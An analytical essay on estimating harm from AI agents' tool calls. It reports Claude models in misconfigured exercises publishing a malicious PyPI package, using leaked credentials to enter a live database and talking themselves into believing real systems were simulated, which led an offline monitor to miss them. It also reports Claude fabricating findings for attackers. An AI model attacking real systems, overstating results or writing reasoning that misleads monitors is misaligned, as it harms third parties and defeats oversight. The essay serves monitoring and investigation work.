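The Mythos 5 transcript contained the most evidence. Claude had found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist, and it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To register, it needed an email address, and most email services required a phone number. It searched for free numbers, tried to find cryptocurrency to buy one, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number. Organisers don't usually expect players to look for cryptocurrency, and Anthropic thinks a human player would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

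The tool results also contained technical signs of live use, such as genuine security certificates and protection against automated sign-ups on PyPI's registration page. Claude noted in its reasoning that the page "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people. One step later, it decided it was in a simulation, citing certificate issuers it didn't recognise and computer clocks that showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

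The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. But one firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter a live database.

The internal research model had more mixed evidence. After its assigned target shut down automatically at 24 hours, the model reasoned at length about whether the internet it could reach was real. A certificate had the genuine one's publicly known fingerprint, but a well-known public storage location was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model judged too fast for a real connection by that route. The connection was real, and an investigator who relied on response times could have made the same mistake.

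In the Opus 4.7 case, the model found a live website with 433 users. It also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", where "ctf" usually stands for capture the flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had broken in earlier and left these accounts there. The accounts were in a real company's database, but their names would look like strong evidence of an exercise to anyone reading the transcript.

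Anthropic had several sources of information outside the transcripts, though its two accounts don't describe a procedure for confirming that each target was real. Working with Irregular, it could establish that the environment had live internet access. PyPI's security systems had removed the package. The affected organisations could check their own systems once Anthropic contacted them.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including tests, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which doesn't rule out milder ones. Finding the four again is a useful check, but Anthropic designed the search after it knew about them, so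 the result can't show how many unknown incidents such a search would miss.

### The same evidence read in and out of context

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote, and describes Claude's reasoning as biased towards finishing the task.

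Anthropic measured the bias directly by showing each tool output from the Mythos 5 incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The separate instances rated 79% of the outputs as likely to be real. In the original run, the model's reasoning described the output as part of the simulation after 72% of actions, didn't address the question after 27%, and clearly treated the evidence as real after only 1% (three cases).

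The comparison isn't quite even, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even among the actions where the original model addressed the question, it treated the evidence as real less than 2% of the time.

The internal research model showed a smaller gap. While it was debating whether the internet was real, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. A separate instance that saw the same pieces one at a time judged 66% of them real. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

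These figures come close to an error rate but cover only one kind of error. Nearly all of the Mythos 5 run came after the model had reached the real internet, and Anthropic reports no matching figure for outputs from a true simulation. A reader that called everything real would have scored 100%. If Mythos 5 also calls 79% of simulated outputs real, its answers don't help tell the two apart. A provider would need both figures before it could rely on such a test. It would also need them for human readers, whom none of these experiments scored.

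The judgment also depends on which model reads the transcript. Anthropic stopped three of the transcripts just before a harmful step, substituted each of nine models for the original, and asked whether the systems were real. On the Opus 4.7 transcript, nearly every model answered yes almost every time. On the Mythos 5 and internal-model transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.1 answered yes about 65% and 79% of the time, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so between 0% and 22% of the time. Two providers using different monitors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same transcript.

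### Asking the model, or watching what it does

A provider can also cut a transcript off at some point and add a question for the model that made the calls. The answers depend heavily on where the cut falls. When the cut came shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and by the time the model published the package it was near zero. It rose again to around 40% after the software replaced the older history with a summary for the second time.

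The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

A model's next actions are no better a guide to whether its target is real. In replays, Anthropic made the tool outputs just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan look more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet the model went ahead about 45% of the time in both conditions. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. So an investigator can't infer from a continued attack that the target was fake.

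The internal model stopped when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

For Opus 4.7, the deciding factor was permission. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part, since it was reachable and had the right name. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old made no difference, and the model still acted against the site in about two-thirds of replays. When Anthropic added a notice to the site's output saying that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and nearly all of those actions only read data. Unlike a genuine-looking certificate, such a notice would also help an investigator judge whether the owner had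 agreed.

A model might call a real system simulated because of its training. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains Claude are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every one of those runs, its reasoning correctly described the environment or the people in it as fake. The model wrote much the same thing on the real internet, so an investigator can't tell from the word "simulation" in its reasoning whether the environment was real.

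### How the monitors did

Anthropic also ran several of its existing monitors over the three incidents from the July report. None of these monitors had covered the incidents when they happened. The first two rows below show the share of actions that each monitor flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident, but only where the model described the harm |
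| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which checks each action first | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Classifiers for cyber misuse, reading the actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |

The offline monitor nearly missed the most serious transcript because Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and the results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

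The internal research model's case suggests that monitors should sometimes read the model's reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing in the messages, calls or results, and caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real company. Anthropic suggests that the transcript alone may not have shown that anyone had been harmed. A provider could reasonably run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and look closely at any transcript where the two results differ.

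The auto-mode classifier had instructions not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and the internal model's run looked unusually like an ordinary one, which may be why the classifier blocked so little. The classifiers for cyber misuse did better because they reacted to the attack itself, without trying to tell whether it was part of an exercise. When they could also read the instructions, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, long before Claude had reached a real company. They can therefore help prevent harm, but their flag doesn't show whether any took place. Anthropic doesn't use them in its cybersecurity tests because they would block a harmless exercise just as readily.

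Anthropic says that a newer monitor, which it built after the incidents to detect attempts to leave a sandbox, catches these behaviours reliably. It hasn't given the monitor's false alarm rate, which a provider would want to know before using it on customers.

### Reading a customer's traffic

In this review, Anthropic had written the instructions and knew that all 141,006 runs were supposed to be tests, so any real company that appeared in them was a sign that something had gone wrong. A provider reading a customer's traffic has neither advantage, and could mistake a test for live use or live use for a test.

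The scan for public addresses would work poorly on customers' transcripts. A public address is suspicious in a sealed exercise, but a customer's agent may contact dozens in an hour of ordinary work. A scan that flagged 2% of Anthropic's transcripts might flag most of a web-browsing agent's.

A clear statement of scope in the prompt would help more. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. An investigator or a monitor can then compare each address in the tool calls with the list. Ordinary customers don't have to do this, and a criminal can write a convincing list of permitted targets. Even so, an agent that acts outside its declared scope is worth investigating.

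The provider can still check some claims against sources outside the transcript. If an agent claims to have published a package on a public registry, the provider can look for it there, though in the Mythos 5 case it would have had less than an hour to find it. If a supposedly fictional target has a domain name, anyone can check whether a real business has registered it. A match doesn't prove that the agent contacted the real business, because a fictional company can share its name, as the Opus 4.7 case shows. The network address in a tool call or result may show which one the agent contacted.

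Repetition can point to a test. If invoice 2291 from Harlow Office Supply appears on thirty different nights, and the account balance is the same each time before the agent pays it, the company is almost certainly rerunning a saved example. The provider can see this only if it keeps the thirty sessions long enough and links them. A single test run, including the first of the thirty, would look like any other payment.

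The payments agent is also harder to judge than the hacking exercises in one respect, because its tool returns much less output. A command line returns pages of text, including certificates, addresses, dates and error messages, and Mythos 5's 79% came from material like that. `create_payment` returns only the word "accepted", so a reader has to rely on the company's other messages.

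## Estimating harm when the effects are out of sight

The company's other messages may convince the provider that the £4,850 transfer for invoice 2291 was submitted to a real bank, but the provider still won't know whether anyone lost money. Even if an employee invented the supplier, the bank may have stopped the transfer, or the company may have recovered the money.

To connect a tool call to a person it harmed, the provider has to ask others, such as the bank and the accounts department, or look for public traces of the activity.

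Occasionally a customer reveals the outcome without being asked. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to develop guidance software for a rocket. Within hours of test-firing the rocket, the group asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic wrote only that the test "appears to have failed", which is about as much as it could infer from those questions. People have more reason to come back after a failure than after a success, so messages like these tend to reveal failures more often than successes.

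### Roughly thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

The best-known attempt to estimate harm from this kind of evidence is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

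Anthropic says the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that the company's investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions". The operators' instructions and Claude's tool calls are enough to show that the group targeted an organisation, but showing that it broke in also requires evidence that a tool worked on somebody else's machine.

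Anthropic didn't name the victims or give their exact number. It also didn't say what it counted as validation or whether any victim had confirmed an intrusion. The transcripts may still have contained fairly good evidence. The group tested some attacks by trying to make the target's system contact a server the group controlled. Such contact is much better evidence than Claude's statement that an attack worked. Anthropic would have received only the group's report of the contact, but the group had little reason to fake it, because Claude needed accurate results to choose its next step.

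The other targets, about twenty-five if "a handful" means about five, may also have been harmed, though this is unconfirmed. Anthropic also saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. If those teams didn't use Claude, their actions would be missing from Anthropic's logs, and those actions might have done the most damage.

Over the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the operation, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. An organisation that gets such a notice can check whether a stolen password opened anything, which files left its network and whose details were in them. It can also say whether it had hired anyone to test its security. The transcripts left this open, because the operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing.

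A target that finds nothing may still have been harmed. When Claude broke into real companies during Anthropic's misconfigured tests, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed.

### Counting what the model claimed

Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the campaign. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries.

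This affects any count of the damage, because Claude also kept the campaign's records. It wrote files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected, the data it had extracted and how far each attack had progressed. These files are the easiest part of the transcripts to tally, but an investigator who relied on them would count passwords that never worked. To correct the count, the investigator has to check the result of each password's login attempt. Login records can't show whether a supposed discovery was already public, so someone has to search for that information elsewhere.

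The attackers had the same problem. Anthropic says they had to check everything Claude claimed. Those checks could help an investigator because they often produce more tool calls. If Claude reports a stolen password and then spends hours querying a database with it, the password probably worked. If nobody uses the password again, it may have been useless, or the group may have passed it to another team.

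Anthropic drew other conclusions from the pattern of the traffic. At its peak, the group's activity reached several operations per second, faster than anyone could type, which is strong evidence of automation. Anthropic also noted that Claude took in far more text than it wrote, and said this "further confirms" that it was analysing stolen information. This argument is weaker. The ratio is evidence that Claude was reading, but only the content could show that the material was stolen, since an agent reviewing its own company's software also reads a lot and writes little.

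### What outsiders could not check

Security researchers were sceptical. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could get them to do. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". The article also questioned how useful the automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded.

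These objections are mostly about how autonomous and how novel the campaign was. Even if Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work is much too high, the number of victims stays the same. A campaign that rarely succeeds can also do serious harm if even one of its intrusions is into a government agency.

The complaint about missing evidence matters more for judging harm. Ars Technica pointed out that Anthropic hadn't detailed the specific techniques, tools or exploitation involved. Anthropic's report also contains no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which defenders can look for in their own records. Without them, an organisation that Anthropic had overlooked couldn't check whether it was a victim, and outside researchers couldn't match the campaign to attacks they had recorded. Private notices help the victims Anthropic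 knows about, but they don't let anyone else check its count of victims.

Anthropic's report doesn't explain the omission. Anthropic may have had decent reasons for it, such as protecting victims' identities or keeping the attackers from learning what investigators had found. The group also relied mainly on open-source tools, so many file fingerprints would also have matched files used by legitimate security testers. A list of the group's network addresses would have been more useful.

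The Ars Technica article contains no answer from Anthropic. Seven months later, the company's own researchers supplied some of the missing detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches the campaign to 30 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It also says the group compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries", again without naming any. Defenders can learn from the list of techniques how the group worked, but it doesn't give them an address to search for.

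Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for many of its cases, so outsiders can test some of those findings in a way they couldn't test the claims about GTG-1002.

### A deception that began outside the conversation

The GTG-1002 transcripts clearly showed that someone was attempting break-ins, but it was unclear how many had succeeded. The dating-app network was harder to recognise as harmful because the deception was, as Anthropic put it, "not visible from inside any exchange".

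These apps were deceptive because the studio advertised them as fully human. Users read that claim before their first message, and it wasn't part of the conversation that reached Claude. Claude did receive the studio's instructions, which told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. But a companion app whose users know they are talking to an AI might use similar instructions to keep the character believable. A provider could find the claim by looking at the app's advertising.

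Anthropic's report doesn't say what first drew the company's attention to the network. According to NDTV's *Dating App Scams Use Gig Workers, AI Chatbots To Deceive Thousands*, a second-hand source, Anthropic noticed one account sending an unusually large number of requests per day. A popular honest app would also send a lot of requests, so the volume could only have been a reason to look closer.

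The developers' documentation was far more incriminating, because an honest companion app has no obvious need for what it described. Anthropic found that it described an interface that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The developers had also given parts of the code different names in each of more than 20 versions so that the app stores wouldn't connect them, and they could hide a link to outside payment companies during a review.

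Anthropic doesn't explain how it obtained the documentation. The studio had used Claude to build the apps as well as to run the personas, so the documentation may well have come from its coding sessions. If so, Anthropic learned from those sessions what was wrong with conversations that looked harmless on their own.

Most of the public evidence still comes from Anthropic. The day after the company published its findings, *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, noted that no independent party had verified them. Matthew Gore-Kormanik, a security researcher, then provided some outside evidence by examining the apps for the technology site The Verge. NDTV reports that he received a video call from a match named "Jennifer" that showed only a moving curtain, and that she complimented his voice although his microphone was off. This fits Anthropic's finding that the apps played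 recorded video when no real person was available. Digital Trends' *Looking for love?* adds that he found shared code and servers behind several supposedly separate apps.

His work supports the claim that the apps were connected and used fakes. But he couldn't have confirmed the operation's size by using the apps, because the studio and its suppliers hold the records of how many conversations took place.

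### People, messages and money

Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. There were about 2.36 million messages in that time, or an average of at most 94 per person. Roughly three in four profiles that users saw were AI personas, and the rest belonged to paid workers.

The 25,000 figure is a count of people exposed to the deception. Most of them presumably believed the advertising, but some didn't, and the studio's software kept track of users who had begun to suspect a bot. The figure also covers only two weeks, and multiplying it to cover the life of the apps would count many of the same people more than once.

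The amount these people lost is unknown. Messaging and matching used up a quota, which users could refill by buying virtual coins. Claude's side of a conversation wouldn't normally show whether the person had paid to continue it. 凤凰网 pointed out that Anthropic gave no figure for losses and didn't say whether any user had gone to the police. Apple and Google may have records of purchases in their stores, but the studio could send users to other payment companies, so those records could be incomplete.

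Some of the harm did appear in the conversations. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued in character, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Those conversations are troubling even without outside evidence. But Anthropic didn't publish the size of its sample, so we can't estimate how many of the 25,000 were in that position.

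Banning the accounts didn't remove the apps. According to Digital Trends, several remained available for months after Anthropic discovered the network, and NDTV found one of them, Kira, still on Google's store on 17 September. These apps may no longer have fake profiles, but the studio could also have moved the personas to another company's model.

### Facts, claims and estimates in the same report

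In its September report, Anthropic words its findings with different degrees of confidence, sometimes within one paragraph. For example, it states as fact that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website, where other people could see it, to pressure the company into paying. At an airline, they "accessed systems holding tens of millions of passenger records". This doesn't establish that tens of millions of people had their records stolen, because the group may not have copied everything it could access. At an energy company, they "claimed" that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. A newspaper could easily list all three as things the group did.

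Some of the figures come from the operators' own software. A Turkish technology company sold clients a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, and its dashboards showed millions of views and likes for a senior official's account. Anthropic said it couldn't verify these numbers because the operator's tools had produced them. They deserve particular suspicion because a company selling influence has an incentive to show its clients large numbers. Anthropic was similarly careful about the claim by the Russian freelancers with the drone swarm that they had government funding.

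Large numbers can also describe what a system was able to do. The surveillance platform in Mali covered roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. We can tell from this how many phones the state could monitor, but not how many people officers looked up or what happened to them afterwards. The platform ran on the customer's own machines with a different AI model, so those searches didn't pass through Anthropic.

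Anthropic tracked 42 targets of the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14. It estimated the stolen databases and other material at 12 to 26 gigabytes. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, even though Anthropic had a month of the attacker's activity to study, so a single figure would have hidden how uncertain the estimate was.

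### When another company sees the same attack

The hotel network intrusions are a rare case in which two large companies described what appears to be the same operation from different positions. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking espionage actor had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The actor changed the settings that direct internet traffic, so guests' devices connected to the actor's servers and received malware.

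Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) described attacks of this kind at the end of July, about six weeks before Anthropic's report. Microsoft had watched them since early May and attributed them to part of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. It credited the security company ReliaQuest with reporting some of the same activity a week earlier. Microsoft observed the attackers using AI in "a significant portion of these operations", and CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* dates the first AI-assisted activity to February.

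Anthropic had the instructions, code and commands that passed through Claude. Microsoft reported malware reaching affected systems and attackers abusing a sign-in process for its own accounts. Microsoft's evidence therefore covers what reached the victims, which a tool-call transcript leaves out. If Anthropic had only Claude's claim that the hotel attacks had worked, Microsoft's observations would be a good reason to believe it.

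The agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings on every point. Anthropic published second, cited Microsoft's work, and described its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard. That reporting may have influenced how Anthropic's investigators read their evidence. A match on the hotel attacks also doesn't confirm the other activity Anthropic attributes to this actor, such as the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. That claim needs separate evidence, most obviously from the authority.

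An outside source can also confirm what a system was for without confirming its effects. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connected to a surveillance company called S2T. The platform the account was building closely matched a sales brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. The brochure predates Anthropic's investigation, so Anthropic's findings can't have influenced it. The brochure also advertised breaking into people's devices, but Anthropic found no evidence that the operation it stopped had done this to anyone.

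### Judging how far propaganda travelled

Public traces are most useful when the harmful product is meant for the public. Anthropic says that it can't see an influence operation once it is live, so it searches for the output elsewhere. It has an advantage over most researchers because it holds the original text. It found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's words exactly. A post on a Moldovan channel that Claude had also helped write had about 2,000 views. An exact match is strong evidence that somebody published the material, although light editing would prevent such a match. Anthropic couldn't tell what share of these outlets' work involved Claude.

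Anthropic compares the reach of different operations using the Breakout Scale, a six-category framework from the Brookings Institution. Category One covers content that stays in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread and public exposure.

| Operation | Output | Where it appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | Among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
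| News sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles | On the network's own sites and X accounts | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | In videos on several channels across three platforms | Three |
| Russian-run media work in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | On FM radio, Telegram and local news sites | Four |

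The amount of text an operation produces is a poor guide to its reach. The French agency was rated a Two despite its nearly 9,000 articles, because few real people seemed to read them, while the operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station. A provider that judged harm by counting calls to a `publish_article` tool would probably have ranked the two in the wrong order.

But the categories are rough. Anthropic gave the Malaysian platform a Two for spreading content over several platforms without reaching authentic communities. It gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three on what sounds like similar evidence, and again found no sign that the operation had reached a wider audience. The scale also measures exposure rather than belief. Listeners in Bangui may have heard a false story on the radio and not believed it.

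Other organisations sometimes provide the lead as well as the confirmation. Anthropic found the Kenyan account after OpenAI told it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform. The investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that also independently confirmed who was involved. A tip makes an operation easier to find, but it also makes it harder to judge how much of the evidence is independent. If Anthropic examines an account because of a tip and comes to share the suspicion, its agreement is not independent of the tip, though its logs may still add new evidence.

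### Scoring an account when the impact is unknown

Investigators never get outside evidence about many accounts, but they still have to decide which ones deserve attention. Guru and colleagues developed the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) for cyber misuse. It scores each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat posed by the person or group behind it, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact.

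ARiES adds the parts of its score, while traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one necessary ingredient will fail. But a provider often has no evidence of impact, and if it enters zero for impact when multiplying, the whole score becomes zero.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference between multiplying and adding scores. Suppose there are three equally weighted parts, each scored out of 10. Someone with clear criminal intent (9) gets a lot of help from Claude in writing working malware (8), and investigators know of no victim (0). Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them gives 17 out of 30, or about 57 on a scale of 100, which keeps the account near the top of the investigators' list.

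Guru and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which an inexperienced user who means no harm experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. A provider would certainly want to know that its model had done this.

When scores are added, very different cases can get the same total. In the invented version, a moderately hostile user (4) who got moderate help (5) and caused serious damage (8) would also score 17. A reader who saw only the 57 couldn't tell whether anyone had been hurt. Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, and accept that they don't predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 got the maximum of 100, which reflects how worrying the campaign was but isn't evidence of how many of the thirty targets the group got into.

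Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched the summaries to the ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. An account with the label "automated exfiltration" used Claude for work of that type, but the label alone doesn't show that any data left a victim's network.

Most of the observed activity was preparation, with 69% of the accounts using Claude to develop capabilities, mainly malware. Exfiltration and impact, the stages at which victims lose data or the use of their systems, each made up only 2.8% of the observations. Guru and colleagues infer from this that attackers use models more in the early stages. That is plausible, but banning an account also cuts its record short, and an attacker may do the later work with other tools. Whatever the reason, anyone estimating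 harm has the fewest records of the stages where the damage happens.

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Lateral movement seems a sensible sign of danger, because someone doing it is probably already inside a network. But Guru and colleagues say such techniques carry the highest weight in their scoring, so some of the difference may come from the scoring itself.

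They also found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection at Anthropic may have contributed, so the rise may not be due only to changes in what attackers did.

The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues chose them because enough was known about their activity to match it to the catalogue. Someone who asked Claude for one small piece of an attack and did the rest elsewhere would probably have left too little evidence to be included, however much damage they caused. The percentages therefore describe the accounts Anthropic understood best, and don't measure how common each kind of misuse is among all its customers.

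## What a provider can estimate across all its tool-call traffic

To see what ordinary traffic looks like, a provider has to sample calls at random from all its customers instead of studying the accounts it has banned. Anthropic did this in a February 2026 study, which appears to be the fullest attempt any provider has published. The researchers wanted to learn how people use agents in general, so they didn't try to decide whether any particular customer had broken the rules.

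### How Anthropic scored a million calls

Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls from its public API, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Because it couldn't link requests into sessions, it had Claude read each call separately, with the customer's instructions and the conversation so far as context. For the payment to Harlow Office Supply, that context would include the invoice but apparently not the reply "accepted", which arrives later. The study therefore classified what the model proposed, based on what the customer had already sent.

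Claude judged each call's field of work, how complex the task was, whether a person was involved, whether the agent had safeguards and whether the action could be undone. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions.

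Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement instead of rigidly defining each level, so that the scores could reflect considerations the researchers hadn't anticipated. The drawback is that a score of 6 has no fixed meaning, so Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions with each other.

The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. The average risk score was 4.8 for moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory, 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records, and 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency for profit. An average can hide a few very risky calls. If 980 calls in a cluster score 2 and the other 20 score 9, the cluster averages 2.14 and looks safe.

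Because privacy rules kept staff from reading the sampled calls, Anthropic checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could. It also let Claude answer "not inferable" instead of guessing. A separate appendix contains the prompts, exact definitions and validation details. The main post describes the errors but gives no error rates.

### What the headline figures can support

Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Most calls scored low for risk. Three other figures could each be too high or too low, though they look reassuring at first.

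| Anthropic's figure | Why the true share could be lower | Why it could be higher |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of calls come from agents that appear to have a safeguard | The instructions may describe a limit that no software enforces | The customer's code may enforce limits that the text doesn't mention |
| 73% appear to have a person involved | Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none | Someone may review the action after the call |
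| 0.8% appear to be irreversible | The tool may be a stand-in, or a manager may stop the action | A routine command may delete data that has no backup |

Anthropic gives a margin of error under half a percentage point for the shares by field of work. It covers only how much the mix of calls might differ from one random sample to another, which is very little with almost a million calls. It doesn't cover the possibility that Claude mislabelled the calls, or that the text left out the relevant fact.

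### Human involvement, seen and unseen

When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, presumably on the internal data, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved. Its mistakes were usually to find human involvement where there was none, which is understandable when a transcript can contain text from people who aren't steering the agent. Anthropic writes in one note that Claude "sometimes" made this mistake and in another that it "often" did. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

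The bound applies only to involvement that appears in the text. Suppose Claude labels 730 of 1,000 calls as involving a person, but only 650 of them did. If managers later review 100 of the other 350 calls, people were involved in 750, more than Claude reported. The transcripts don't show whether the later reviews outnumber the mistaken labels.

Anthropic also found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that people can't practically approve every step of a long job, and that complex jobs may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. It saw this tendency in Claude Code but couldn't measure users' experience on the public API.

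At least part of the gap in visible human involvement is probably real. For classifier errors to explain all of it, they would have to be far more common on simple tasks. Suppose people were involved equally often in both groups, and Claude never missed a person who was visible in the text. To report 87% for simple calls and 67% for complex ones, Claude would have to wrongly detect a person in at least 61% of the simple calls that had none, and possibly more if it also made mistakes on the complex ones. That error rate seems too high for a classifier that Anthropic was willing to use.

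People don't necessarily supervise complex work less overall, even if its tool calls look less supervised. A developer might leave an agent alone for an hour while it writes a compiler, so that every call in that hour looks unsupervised, then test the result thoroughly before using it.

Surveys of people who run agents can reveal some of this later review. Stein cites one in which 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. But respondents may describe their company's policy more accurately than its habits, and a limit on steps doesn't mean that someone reviews each call.

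A provider could also inspect the agent's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for the actions it permits and the human oversight it builds in, without running the agent. For the payments company, this code could show that nothing over £1,000 leaves the queue without a manager's approval, but not whether the manager reads the invoices before approving them. The customer keeps this code, so the provider would have to ask for it.

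### Why rare events are harder to count

About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example. With perfect labels, a provider could use a sample this large to estimate the share to within about 0.02 percentage points. But a small error rate in the labels could make that estimate badly wrong.

Suppose Claude recognises 90% of irreversible calls and wrongly marks 0.5% of reversible ones as irreversible. These rates are invented, but a 0.5% error rate would be very good for this kind of work. A standard correction gives the true share:

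true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

= (0.008 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0034

The true share would be about 0.34%, less than half of what Claude reported. If Claude instead made no false positives but recognised only half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. False positives would affect the software engineering figure much less. If Claude missed no real cases and had a false positive rate of 0.5%, a reported share of 50% would correspond to a true share of 49.7%.

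A provider that knew its error rates could therefore correct the total, but it still wouldn't know which calls were mislabelled. In the first example, only about 38% of the 8,000 calls marked irreversible would actually be irreversible.

Measuring error rates requires comparing the labels with a record of what happened. Anthropic did this for its own coding product. A model labelled each session by its main kind of work, and the researchers compared the labels with automatically recorded data, including whether any lines of code had been added or deleted. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. A provider has no similar record for a tool that the customer runs unless the customer supplies one.

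Internal data can fill only part of the gap, because what matters is the classifier's error rate on customers' calls. If Anthropic's staff use agents mostly for software, a classifier that works well on their calls may do worse on calls involving payments, medical records or fire alarms.

### Calls, agents and customers

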